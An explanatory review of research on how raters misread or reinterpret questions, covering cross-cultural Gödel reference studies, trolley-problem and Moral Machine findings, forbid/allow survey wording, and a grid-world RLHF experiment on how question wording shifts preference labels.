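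In 2015, Sytsma, Livengood and two colleagues tested whether Western and East Asian raters would give more similar answers to the clarified version. They gave the four versions to Americans in English and to Japanese speakers in translation. The American figure rose from 31 per cent on John's perspective to 69 per cent on the clarified version, while the Japanese figure stayed between about 30 and 41 per cent across all four versions. The researchers concluded that the cultural difference remains after controlling for point of view.

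Van Dongen and colleagues pooled the results for the clarified wording separately. With that wording, 66 per cent of Westerners and 39 per cent of East Asians gave causal-historical answers, compared with 55 and 36 per cent with the original wording. Clarification raised the Western figure by 11 points and the East Asian figure by only 3, so the gap grew from 19 to 27 percentage points.

The risk ratio, however, fell slightly, from 1.36 to 1.31. As before, it uses only the probes given to both groups, here three of the six. Its confidence interval (1.17 to 1.47) covers most of the interval for the original wording, so there is no good evidence that clarification changed the relative difference. Van Dongen and colleagues ask readers to treat the finding with caution. The East Asian results were also inconsistent. The team estimates that a new study could plausibly find anything from 20 to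 62 per cent.

It is fairly clear that a gap remained and that Western answers changed more. Most East Asian raters may have understood the original question as intended and disagreed with Kripke, or the translation may not have conveyed the clarification to them.

### Cantonese, Chinese and Japanese

Students in Hong Kong had read the 2004 scenarios in English, which was not their first language. The philosopher Barry Lam suspected that this mattered, and in 2010 he reported a study in which Cantonese speakers read a story in Cantonese. In the story, a group of people believe only one thing about Shakespeare, that he wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, but a man called Spencer actually wrote the play. Cantonese speakers tended to say that these people are talking about Shakespeare, as English speakers did.

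Machery, Deutsch and colleagues (2010) replied in *Semantic intuitions* by swapping the languages. They gave the Gödel story in Chinese to 71 students at the University of Hong Kong, and 61 per cent chose the descriptivist answer. Of 82 Americans who read it in English, 62 per cent chose the causal-historical one. They also gave Lam's Shakespeare story in English to 19 people in Hong Kong, and 18 gave the causal-historical answer. The answers varied greatly with the story but little with its language.

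This answers Lam's objection, but it creates a problem for the original interpretation, because people at the same university looked like descriptivists when they read about Gödel and like followers of Kripke when they read about Shakespeare. Machery and colleagues attribute the difference to two details of Lam's story. One is that the answer options used the names "Shakespeare" and "Spencer", and calling a man Shakespeare already treats the name as his. The other is the phrase "a group of people", which suggests that everyone else knows more about Shakespeare. A descriptivist could then rely on the fuller description that most speakers have, including *Hamlet*, *Macbeth* and the sonnets. That description still fits Shakespeare, because the story takes only one play away from him.

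Lam also wondered whether the Hong Kong students had treated "Gödel" as a name like "Jack the Ripper", which people use for whoever committed certain murders. Machery and colleagues answered that treating "Gödel" this way amounts to having a descriptivist intuition about it. Heck thinks this is confused. Someone who says that "Jack the Ripper" would have referred to a different man if that man had committed the murders merely knows what kind of name it is. By the same reasoning, a rater could mistake "Gödel" for a name of that kind without having an unusual view of names in general.

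Japanese has no articles, which raised a subtler difficulty. In translation, option A reads something like "person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic". Izumi, Kasaki and colleagues, in *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation in Judgments about Reference*, point out that such a phrase can mean either a particular person in the story or just someone or other who made the discovery. They compare the English sentence "John is talking about a perpetual motion machine", which can be true even though no such machine exists, because it reports what John takes himself to be discussing. If Japanese raters understood the options this way, A was the right answer whatever they thought about names, because John takes himself to be talking about a discoverer and has no thoughts about a thief.

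To test this, Izumi and colleagues gave Japanese university students either the 2015 translation or a revised one. The causal-historical answer drew 31 per cent of 111 students on the old version and 50 per cent of 110 on the new. The new version differed in several ways, so a second experiment with 1,062 students took the changes apart:

| Change to the Japanese answer options | Causal-historical answers (%) |
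|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Added *sono*, roughly "the" or "that" | 36 |
| Added *sono* and "who appeared in the text" | 44 |
| Added clarifying phrases, such as "whom John doesn't know" | 62 |
| Added all of these | 55 |

These results count against the theory that prompted them. Adding the nearest Japanese equivalent of "the" had no effect, as Izumi and colleagues acknowledge. The phrases that changed raters' answers were about what John doesn't know and what people widely believe, and they are close to the ones Sytsma and Livengood had used to fix the point of view. The results also count against the claim that Japanese raters give the same answers however the question is worded. With a different translation, clarifying the question shifted their answers by 25 points.

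Izumi and colleagues blame a short bracketed remark for its failure to move them in 2015. In the English version of option A, the person had made the discovery "unbeknownst to John". The Japanese version put the remark in a separate clause, "John doesn't know this", where "this" could refer to the whole sentence. A reader might then think that John doesn't know whom he is talking about.

Izumi and colleagues suggest that Japanese and English speakers may not differ at all. They compare their 50 per cent with the 56.5 per cent of Americans who chose the causal-historical answer in 2004, but their Japanese question had been clarified and the English one had not. A fairer comparison is between the 62 per cent of 215 Japanese students who saw only the clarifying phrases and the 69 per cent of 143 Americans who saw the clarified version in 2015. Chance could easily produce a difference of that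 size in samples this small, but a true difference of 15 points could also go undetected. Nobody in either study gave the improved Japanese wording and its English counterpart to both groups at once.

### Which description fits Gödel

Answers of B are also hard to interpret, because a descriptivist can choose B too. The experiment doesn't specify which description John attaches to the name "Gödel". John learned in college that Gödel proved the theorem and, in effect, that Gödel is the man mathematicians credit with it. If the description is "the man who proved the theorem", it fits Schmidt. If it is "the man known for proving the theorem", it fits the thief, and a descriptivist should choose B.

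The clarified wording makes this worse, since it describes the man in option B as widely believed to have discovered the theorem. Some of the rise in causal-historical answers may therefore come from raters who still held John's point of view and chose option B because its description suited John's Gödel. The percentages don't distinguish these raters from those who abandoned John's point of view.

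Jeske Toorman and Jussi Haukioja raise a related worry in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*. Every reader of the story learns that Gödel stole the proof. If raters answer according to what "Gödel" means to them after reading, a descriptivist could attach the description "the man who stole the proof" to the name and therefore choose B. Descriptivism and the causal-historical view would then predict the same answer.

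The cultural gap grew when Li and colleagues replaced the dog race with acts that need no official recognition, so it is less clear that a choice between descriptions explains the gap.

### Taking Emily's side

Li (2021) proposed that the gap comes from the point of view raters adopt when the question doesn't specify one. The idea came from a game in which one player tells another which objects to move. The player giving instructions can't see all the objects, so "the small candle" may not mean the smallest candle the other player can see. Chinese players found the right object faster than American players did, and their own view misled them less. A later reanalysis found that players from both countries start from their own view, but the Chinese players correct for it sooner.

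Li expected the same habit to affect judgements about names. In one of Li's stories, a man called Basil builds a hospital overnight and leaves town for ever. The mayor sees a builder called Flint inside and tells everyone that Flint built it. Years later Emily learns this at school and repeats it to her father. Researchers usually ask raters whether Emily is right and count "no" as the causal-historical answer.

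Li added two versions with a definite point of view. In one, Emily gives her answer in class, and raters say whether her teacher, who has learned the same false history, will give her extra credit. In the other, a puppet called Kermit has read the whole story, knows about Basil, and nevertheless says that Flint built the hospital. Between 30 and 40 people in each country answered each version, with four stories apiece. These are the percentages of "no" answers:

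| Question | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Is Emily right? | 90 | 32 |
| Will the teacher give Emily extra credit? | 33 | 23 |
| Is Kermit right? | 95 | 85 |

The 58-point gap shrinks to 10 points in both new versions. Americans judged Emily much as they judged Kermit, while Chinese participants judged her much as they thought her teacher would. In a second experiment, 73 Chinese participants each answered all three kinds of question. They answered "no" 44 per cent of the time for Emily, 12 per cent for the teacher and 77 per cent for Kermit. Evidently, people can easily change their point of view when the question calls for it.

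The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it looks for Li's claim that point of view explains most of the difference. As Li admits, the answers about the teacher and Kermit are compatible with any theory of names. The teacher will reward Emily for repeating the lesson, no matter who "Flint" refers to. Kermit has read that Basil built the hospital but says something else. So even if Chinese and American raters had different theories of reference, they would have given similar answers to these two questions.

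The explanations Li asked raters to write are better evidence. Raters in both countries who thought Emily was right tended to say that she had only repeated what she had been taught. "From Emily's perspective, she is right," one wrote. Those who thought she was wrong pointed out that Basil had built the hospital. Hardly any of the explanations were about the name "Flint". Explanations after the fact can be rationalisations, but these also suggest a simpler misreading. "Right" can mean that a statement is true or that a person gave the answer one should expect of her, much as it could mean moral or merely wise in the story of the sister and her boss.

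The same thing happens among Europeans. Filippo Domaneschi and Massimiliano Vignolo gave Italians a version of this task and asked those who had judged Emily's claim true what they had meant. According to Li, about 74 per cent of the time they had understood it from Emily's perspective. So the reading that Li finds more often in China is also natural in Italy, and any difference between countries would be in how many people adopt it.

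Li later wrote a book on the subject, *The Referential Mechanism of Proper Names*. D'Agruma's *An experimental defense of the causal-historical theory of reference for proper names* draws on an earlier critical notice of that book, which raises the question of whether one can infer from results about points of view that names are themselves ambiguous. That inference needs an argument, because a rater who expects the teacher to reward Emily and thinks Kermit is wrong may take "Flint" to mean the same man in both cases.

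### Asking in other ways

The problem may be asking people about language in the first place. The philosopher Genoveva Martí objected that the 2004 question collects opinions about how a name works, when a theory of reference should explain how people use it. Many researchers have therefore moved to truth-value judgements, such as the question about Emily, in which raters say whether a statement containing the name is true.

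Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot used such a task with Americans in 2018. They adapted the story of Tsu Ch'ung Chih, the astronomer who stole the discovery of the solstice times, and asked whether the statement that he was a thief and a liar is true. Eighty-one per cent said yes, which is the causal-historical answer. For another statement, where "true" was the descriptivist answer, 95 per cent gave the causal-historical answer. Both figures are far higher than the 58 per cent of American students who agreed with Kripke in 2004 by choosing B for John.

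But more agreement need not mean a better question. Toorman and Haukioja suspected that raters were repeating the narrator, who has just told them that the man stole his discovery. To test this, they kept the structure of the stories but replaced the names with invented words for tools and games. In one version, students hear that an instrument called a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields. In fact these instruments measure the spectrum of light, and nobody has noticed. Participants were asked whether it is true that a magnometer can be used to measure the spectrum of light. "True" is the counterpart of the causal-historical answer. But a magnometer is presumably defined by what it does, so if the task measured whether people hold a causal-historical theory, few should answer "true". In the larger of two experiments with British participants, 69 per cent gave that answer.

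Toorman and Haukioja found majorities of this kind in ten of the twelve control stories in that experiment. They then checked whether people unexpectedly treat words for tools and games as Kripke treats names. Participants read about new tools and games that matched the old descriptions but had a different structure or material. Most participants, from 60 to 98 per cent, said that the old word still applied, although the lowest figure, for "magnometer", could have been due to chance. So something in the format of the stories probably produced the control answers.

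The two exceptions among the twelve were both modelled on the 2004 question. When participants read about Gödel, 74 per cent gave the causal-historical answer, compared with 49 per cent for the tool and 31 per cent for the game. On this test the much-criticised original question distinguished names from other words better than most of its replacements. Toorman and Haukioja prefer to go by the overall pattern, and 49 per cent is still a lot of causal-historical answers about a tool. Since all their participants were British, they can't tell whether people elsewhere are less inclined to repeat the narrator.

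Researchers can also look at how people use a name when nobody is asking them about it. Devitt and Porot tested usage as well as judgements, and Heck thinks that ordinary usage was Kripke's real evidence. Suppose someone knows Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic, looks him up, and reads that he didn't discover them. The reader may lose interest in Peano, but won't conclude that the rest of the article makes false claims about Dedekind, who did. People behave as though the name had referred to Peano throughout, and presumably so do many who would choose option A in a questionnaire.

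### What a clarified wording can establish

Many studies have now found a difference between Western and East Asian answers to the Gödel question, but much of it may still be a difference in how people read the question. Repeated findings are not evidence against this, because if one group tends to take the speaker's point of view and the other the narrator's, researchers will find the same gap each time they ask the same ambiguous question.

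Some simple arithmetic explains why the percentages can't settle the matter. Suppose that a share *s* of raters answer from John's point of view and always choose A, and that a share *p* of the remaining raters choose B. The proportion who choose B is then

B = (1 − s) × p

If 36 per cent of a group choose B, it may be that everyone understood the question as intended and 36 per cent agree with Kripke. It could equally be that 52 per cent took John's point of view and three-quarters of the rest agree with Kripke. If 55 per cent of a second group choose B, and about 27 per cent of them took John's point of view, then three-quarters of the rest agree with Kripke there too, and the two groups have the same views about names. These calculations assume that everyone who took John's point of view chose A. That assumption is too strong, since 22 per cent of Americans chose B even when Sytsma and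 Livengood asked what John thinks, but relaxing it makes the problem harder by adding another unknown.

A clarified wording is meant to reduce *s* to zero, but researchers can't confirm from the answers alone that it has. Sytsma and Livengood thought their narrator's version was clear until they saw the responses, which led them to write another. The Japanese translation of that second attempt seems to have failed for reasons that its authors did not notice, and the clarifying phrases may have given descriptivists a new reason to choose B. Heck advises testing whether a new wording allows only the intended reading before using it to compare people.

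The same caution applies when a developer rewrites an ambiguous instruction and agreement among raters rises from 55 to 66 per cent. The new wording has changed some answers, but the other 34 per cent of raters may understand it and disagree, or they may still be answering the old question.

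## How raters fill gaps in moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas seem less likely to lead raters to answer the wrong question, because experimenters fix the facts. In the best-known dilemma, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Raters learn exactly who will die in each case, so their answers should depend only on whether they think the sacrifice is right.

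Psychologists call an answer that accepts the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. They call an answer that rejects it "deontological", after theories based on duties and rights. The labels apply whatever the rater's reasons. Someone can refuse to push the man without believing in any such duty, for instance because they doubt his body would stop the trolley.

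### Doubting the stipulated outcome

*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), by Arseny Ryazanov and colleagues, reports seven studies with 968 participants that tested whether people accept the outcomes they read about. Even when explicitly told what an action would lead to, participants relied on their own estimates of what was likely, and those estimates influenced their moral judgements.

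Doubt of this kind can make a utilitarian look like a deontologist. As *Decisions in moral dilemmas* points out, someone who cares only about consequences may refuse to push the man if they aren't sure he would stop the trolley. Suppose a rater thinks that the five will die with probability *q* if nobody acts, and that the man's body would stop the trolley with probability *p*. Pushing him costs one life for certain and saves 5 × q × p lives on average. A rater who simply counts lives should therefore push only if

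5 × q × p > 1

The dilemma stipulates that the man will stop the trolley (*p* = 1) and that the five cannot jump clear (*q* = 1), so pushing is clearly better. But a rater might give the man a 40 per cent chance of stopping the trolley and the five a 45 per cent chance of failing to jump clear. Pushing would then kill the man to save an average of 0.9 lives, so this rater should refuse.

If the five are sure to die otherwise, a rater who strictly counts lives would refuse to kill one person only if *p*, the chance that the killing saves the five, were below 20 per cent. Most people are probably not so strict. A rater who would kill one person only to save at least three on average would refuse if *p* were below 60 per cent.

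Raters' beliefs about what would happen complicate comparisons between the two versions of the trolley problem. More people approve of pulling the lever than of pushing the man, and psychologists usually explain the gap by the intention to harm him or the physical force involved. But it is also easier to believe that a lever would divert a trolley than that a man's body would stop one. Ryazanov and colleagues warn that features such as intention may affect judgements partly by changing how likely the outcomes seem, so some of the gap may come from beliefs about whether each action would work.

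Körner, Joffe and Deutsch varied the plausibility of dilemmas directly in *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019), and found more deontological judgements when plausibility was low. They considered two explanations. People may weigh costs and benefits, as in the calculation above, and expect less benefit from a plan they don't believe in. Or they may resent an artificial choice with implausibly few options and resist the answer they feel pushed towards. In the second case, an experimenter could easily mistake an objection to the experiment for a principle about killing.

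A more realistic setting does not necessarily solve the problem. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes an experiment with a dilemma about triage, the process of deciding which patients to treat first. Participants were more willing to choose the utilitarian action when it was plausible, but no more likely to judge it morally acceptable. How realistic they found the whole scenario did not predict either answer. An experimenter who asks only "Was this realistic?" could therefore miss the doubts that affect people's choices. It is unclear why plausibility affected judgements in the 2019 research but only choices here.

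### What is acceptable and what I would do

The difference between judging and choosing matters because researchers have sometimes used the two kinds of question interchangeably. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) asked 240 students both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" after each of 15 moral dilemmas. The students gave the utilitarian answer 43 per cent of the time to the first question and 51 per cent to the second, so they sometimes said they would do things they had just called unacceptable.

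The students also answered nine problems with no moral content, such as whether to replace a television when repairing it would cost the same. The two questions produced the same result on these problems, and 89 per cent of the answers were sensible. A general habit of saying yes to "Would you…?" is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in the moral dilemmas.

In half of the questionnaires, the researchers varied the potential victim's relationship to the student. These are the percentages of utilitarian answers:

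| Potential victim | "Is it acceptable to…?" | "Would you…?" |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, child or sibling | 38 | 30 |
| More distant relative | 42 | 40 |
| Friend | 43 | 49 |
| Stranger | 50 | 58 |

More students said they would make the sacrifice than said it was acceptable when the victim was a stranger, but the reverse was true when the victim was a close relative. The differences in the middle two rows could be due to chance. The number of people saved, which varied in the other questionnaires, affected answers to both questions equally.

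Tassy and colleagues suggest that people judge an act from the outside but choose it from their own point of view, where the personal consequences count for more. If so, a rater who silently turns "Is it permissible?" into "What would I do?" will tend to answer differently, and the direction of the error will depend on whom the rater pictures on the track. The answer may also reflect the rater's personality. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits chose the utilitarian action more often, but their traits did not predict what they judged acceptable.

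Neither experiment shows how often raters make this substitution. The students saw the two questions one after the other, which encouraged them to look for a difference, while a rater who sees only one question has no such prompt.

### Wording and answer options

An experimenter can also describe the same act in different ways, for example by saying that pulling the lever in the trolley problem saves five people or that it kills one. In 1996, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported that people agreed more readily with the same option when its wording mentioned the lives it would save than when it mentioned the deaths it would cause.

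The answer options in the Moral Machine became a subject of dispute. On this website, millions of visitors decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. They chose between two outcomes that differed in features such as the number, age, sex and social status of the people who would die. The Moral Machine team concluded in 2018 that people wanted cars to spare the young over the old and, less strongly, women over men. But visitors had to choose one of the outcomes and could not answer that a car should ignore such features.

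In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men, and 87.7 per cent chose to save the women. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9 per cent did so.

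The two results are consistent. Since the groups were random, their views should have been similar, so at least 85 per cent of people would presumably save the women if forced to choose and ignore sex if allowed to. The forced question measures what people choose when their preferred answer isn't available. Bigman and Gray compare it to making people choose between killing black and white pedestrians. People's choices might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean they wanted cars to discriminate by race.

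In their reply, the Moral Machine team objected that the new third option was more attractive partly because of its wording. The first two options mentioned killing, whereas the third was about treating lives equally. An equally accurate description of the third option would be killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this objection and run a second study, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The team pointed out that with this wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

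The objection is a good one, but the main finding remains. With the harsher wording, 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore sex, and 84.7 per cent wanted them to ignore social status. Differences in participants may also explain some of the fall in these figures, because the second study recruited only Americans and used a different online panel. The clearest change was on lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

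The team's other evidence came from the website itself, where visitors who had made 13 decisions could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each feature should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, the midpoint was the most common setting for sex and fitness, where the forced choices had already shown only weak preferences. For social status, visitors favoured high-status people in the forced choices but equal treatment on the sliders. The team accepted that in this case an explicit option had revealed something the forced choices had not.

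Whether people want cars to favour the young is still in dispute. Most slider users did, but about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The sliders were also flawed because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices. Someone who had just saved several children found the age slider already set towards the young and had to move it to choose equality. The team found a similar pattern when they counted only sliders that people had moved, but the starting position could still have influenced where people stopped.

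The two sides had also asked different questions. Visitors to the website weighed age against other features, while Bigman and Gray's participants chose a general policy on age alone. A person could reasonably want a rule that ignores age and still let age decide a particular case. The team acknowledged that people's preferences may be fragmented and inconsistent, in which case neither format reveals a settled opinion. The same problem may arise when raters must prefer one AI response to another and cannot mark a tie.

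### Trolley problems around the world

The effects of doubt, wording and answer options would matter less for comparisons between countries if they were the same everywhere, which researchers have mostly had to assume. The Moral Machine website also offered the switch, footbridge and "loop" versions of the traditional trolley problem, without self-driving cars. In the loop version, the side track curves back towards the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits one person and stops. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, who used the site in ten languages.

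In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in the switch version and least willing in the footbridge version. The averages across countries were 81 per cent for the switch, 72 for the loop and 51 for the footbridge. Awad and colleagues think this consistent order reflects basic mental processes that people everywhere share.

The lower approval of pushing the man across countries probably does reflect shared psychological processes, but those processes may not all be moral. The researchers tried to prevent doubts about the footbridge case by specifying that the large man weighed enough to slow the trolley and that the bystander did not. However, Ryazanov's participants still relied on their own estimates after reading explicit outcomes. If people in every country find it hard to believe that a man can stop a trolley, they will approve less of pushing him, even if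 they have no special objection to pushing. The website did not ask visitors what they thought would happen, so its data can't distinguish doubt that pushing would work from a moral objection to it.

Overall willingness to sacrifice varied a good deal. Americans accepted sacrifice much more often than people in China or Japan. But acceptance in the United States was near the highest among the Western countries, and acceptance in China and Japan was near the lowest among the Asian ones, so studies comparing only these countries have probably exaggerated the difference between East and West. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so people outside industrial societies do not always reject such sacrifices.

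Awad and colleagues related the differences to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, it correlated with accepting the sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch and 0.64 for the footbridge. Earlier research found that people trust someone less if that person endorses such sacrifices. Losing a friend's trust matters more where new friends are hard to find, so people there may be more careful about what they endorse.

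Social pressure may also explain why raters disagree, alongside different values and different readings of the scenario. Two people might understand the footbridge dilemma the same way and privately agree about it, but only one might be willing to say so. Awad and colleagues think that social pressure could either keep people from voicing an opinion or change the opinion itself. They also caution that the visitors they studied were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who completed a survey, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32.

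A second international project took more care to check what participants had understood. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouping the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Greene's team had found that Americans object more to a killing when the killer uses personal force, such as pushing someone with a pole instead of operating a switch. They had also found that force mattered more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others than when it was a side effect.

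Participants rated how acceptable the act was on a scale from 1 to 9. To measure the strength of the evidence for the interaction, Bago and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the effect exists than if it does not. They required a value above 10 to conclude that the effect was present and below 0.1 to conclude that it was absent. These are the results for the trolley dilemmas:

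| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who found the material confusing (%) | 19.4 | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| Fall in acceptability when the killer uses force (points) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Bayes factor for the interaction | 0.6 | 9.4 | 150 billion |
| Participants in the test of the interaction | 323 | 690 | 2,971 |

People in all three clusters objected to personal force. Only the Western results clearly showed the interaction, but it may also exist among Eastern participants. A Bayes factor of 0.6 is hardly evidence either way, and the Eastern sample was far smaller than the 1,800 people the researchers wanted.

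The first row of the table shows that Eastern participants were about twice as likely as Western ones to find the material confusing. The researchers suspect that this confusion may have hidden the interaction in a second set of dilemmas, about a speedboat and people drowning at sea. Greene's team had originally written these dilemmas for Americans. Translators had checked each version by translating it back and trying it on two people outside academia, but the texts were evidently still not equally clear.

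Bago and colleagues excluded confused participants from the main analysis, along with people who failed attention checks or already knew about trolley problems. These and other exclusions removed 81 per cent of the sample. When the researchers included everyone, they found strong evidence of the interaction in the Eastern cluster for the trolley dilemmas, but not for the speedboat ones. They could not tell whether the larger sample alone explained this.

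Excluding confused people removes only those who know they are confused, so anyone who has confidently misread the story stays in. The attention checks helped by asking which physical action the story described, but a person can answer that correctly and still doubt that the action would work. Participants also said whether they found the scenario realistic, but the researchers kept the sceptics in because excluding them had made no difference in Greene's experiments. Since participants typed reasons for their answers, a later analysis could check whether people in one cluster more often refused because they expected the plan to fail.

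### Supplying a motive

Readers fill in people's intentions as well as the consequences of their actions. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) included stories that left out the character's intention. In one, a man takes a bag that belongs to someone else. Some participants heard that he had seen expensive things inside, and others heard that it contained nothing of value. Across the stories, giving the character a motive made judgements harsher by about as much as saying that an act was deliberate rather than accidental. The simplest explanation is that participants inferred an intention from the motive and judged the character accordingly.

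The study involved 322 people in Los Angeles, the rural community of Storozhnitsa and eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. Besides theft, the stories described hitting someone, poisoning a village well and eating a forbidden food. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and what others would think of them.

Overall, the odds of a judgement one point more severe were about five times as high when the person had an intention or motive. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. There was no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. But virtually every society excused a man who hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Opinions differed more about a man who hit someone because he mistook a playful scuffle for a real fight.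 People in Los Angeles largely excused him, while people on Yasawa did not.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the ratings were comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), he pointed out that people on Yasawa had given nearly the same mild rating to theft, poisoning and assault, whether deliberate or not. Perhaps they thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer, a habit that survey researchers call a response style. Sperber also noted that the theft took place between strangers, although people on Yasawa nearly all know each other, and earlier research had found that they consider stealing from a tourist resort less serious than stealing from a fellow villager. They may have been judging a different kind of theft than people in Los Angeles were.

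The same islanders judged a man who hit someone in self-defence more leniently than one who had no excuse, so a habit of choosing the middle of the scale can't be the whole explanation. They were making distinctions, though not the ones the researchers had expected. Barrett and colleagues mention another possibility, that people in that part of the Pacific often consider it wrong to speculate about others' reasons. Someone following this norm might have a good idea why the man took the bag but choose not to let it affect the rating.

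Clark Barrett replied to Sperber in the comments. Participants who called an act bad usually also thought that it deserved punishment and would damage the person's reputation, so they were probably making moral judgements of some kind rather than using "bad" in a non-moral sense. But Barrett granted that "some, much, or all" of the variation could come from differences in how people interpreted the scenarios. The researchers had asked participants whether each act was intentional, which could show whether they understood that a man had tripped, but not what they took "how bad" to mean.

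Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people in Madagascar understand that intention matters, even in cases of incest. They can seem indifferent to intention when they talk about incest, because they expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple didn't know they were related. But they are considering both whether the couple are to blame and what such an act means for society as a whole. Someone who rates an unwitting couple's act as "very bad" may be judging what it means for society while considering the couple blameless.

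## How the rating question changes the labels

Researchers can test how much a question itself matters by showing everyone the same item and changing only the wording or layout around it. In a survey experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked a random half of his sample whether they would forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54 per cent said yes. He asked the other half whether they would allow such speeches, and 75 per cent said no. Refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it, but the two figures differ by 21 points, so it seems that at least a fifth of people would neither have forbidden the speeches nor allowed them.

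According to *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016), the usual explanation for the gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions is that "forbid" sounds harsh, so people hesitate to endorse it, whereas "allow" can sound like encouragement. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* attributes part of the gap to people who don't care either way and say no to both questions because they want neither a ban nor a permission. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this idea.

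*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* offers a different explanation, that people hold the same attitude whichever verb they read but express it differently in their answers. Someone who mildly dislikes the speeches might answer "no" to both questions, because forbidding them seems too strong and allowing them too generous. If so, both questions are equally valid, and neither 54 nor 75 per cent is the true share of opponents.

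Later attempts to repeat Rugg's result sometimes found no effect or the reverse, although a meta-analysis found the same asymmetry overall. Holleman and colleagues tested a wider range of verbs in 2014, on a website that helped voters in Utrecht compare their views with the parties' positions. For example, some of the 31,112 users rated a statement about allowing polluting cars in the city centre, while others rated one about banning them. On a five-point scale, negative verbs made answers only 0.05 points more favourable, on average, to the subject of the statement. But the researchers estimate that the effect for 80 per cent of such statements lies between −0.59 and +0.69 points, so an analyst can't correct for a negative verb by subtracting a standard amount.

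The wording had the most effect on users with little education or interest in politics, and hardly any on the most educated or interested. If one group follows politics less closely than another, the same change of verb can therefore shift its answers more and create a gap between the groups.

### Outcomes and decisions in a grid world

Rugg's two questions were supposed to be equivalent, but a developer who asks raters to compare two examples of an AI system's behaviour can choose between questions with different meanings, and may not realise that the choice matters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three such questions in a simple game where everyone had learned the same goals.

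Raters practised driving a delivery vehicle around a grid. They lost 1 point for each move on an ordinary road, gained 1 for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Hitting a sheep lost them 50 points and ended the game. The raters then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long, that began on the same square. Because everyone had learned the same scoring rules, a difference between groups was more likely to come from the question they were asked than from what they valued.

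A rater can judge a path by its partial return, which is the total of the points collected along it. Most RLHF methods for behaviour that unfolds over several steps assume that people do this. A rater can also go by regret, which is how many points the driver's choices have thrown away compared with perfect play. When moves involve no chance, the formula is

regret = best total from the start − (points so far + best total from the end of the path)

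Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination, with no coins on the way. Its best option is to drive straight there, which scores 50 − 5 = 45 points. One path goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the third, ending eight moves from the destination. The other goes three moves towards the destination and picks up nothing.

| | Coin path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
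| Points so far (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Best total from the end of the path | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible final total | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The coin path is better by 1 point on partial return but worse by 5 on regret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, about 73 per cent of labels should favour the coin path if raters go by partial return, and fewer than 1 per cent if they go by regret. A developer who assumes the wrong rule would misinterpret the labels.

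One group of raters answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" Another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers intended to bring out partial return. For regret, they asked a third group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" There were nine people in each group, and each judged 50 pairs. These are the percentages of labels that matched each rule:

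| Rule | Neutral question | Question aimed at this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Asking about immediate outcomes produced a modest but statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking about decision-making made no detectable difference, perhaps because many raters had already taken "prefer" to be about decisions. In the neutral group, which was asked "Which path do you prefer?", regret predicted the labels much better than partial return, which did little better than chance. The question was therefore not neutral in effect, although the researchers were not trying to influence raters with it.

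The experiment was very small, and the researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants, most of them for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The significance tests also compared individual labels, not people, so one or two unusual raters could have strongly influenced the results. The experiment is safer to use as evidence that the rating question can shift labels than as an estimate of how much.

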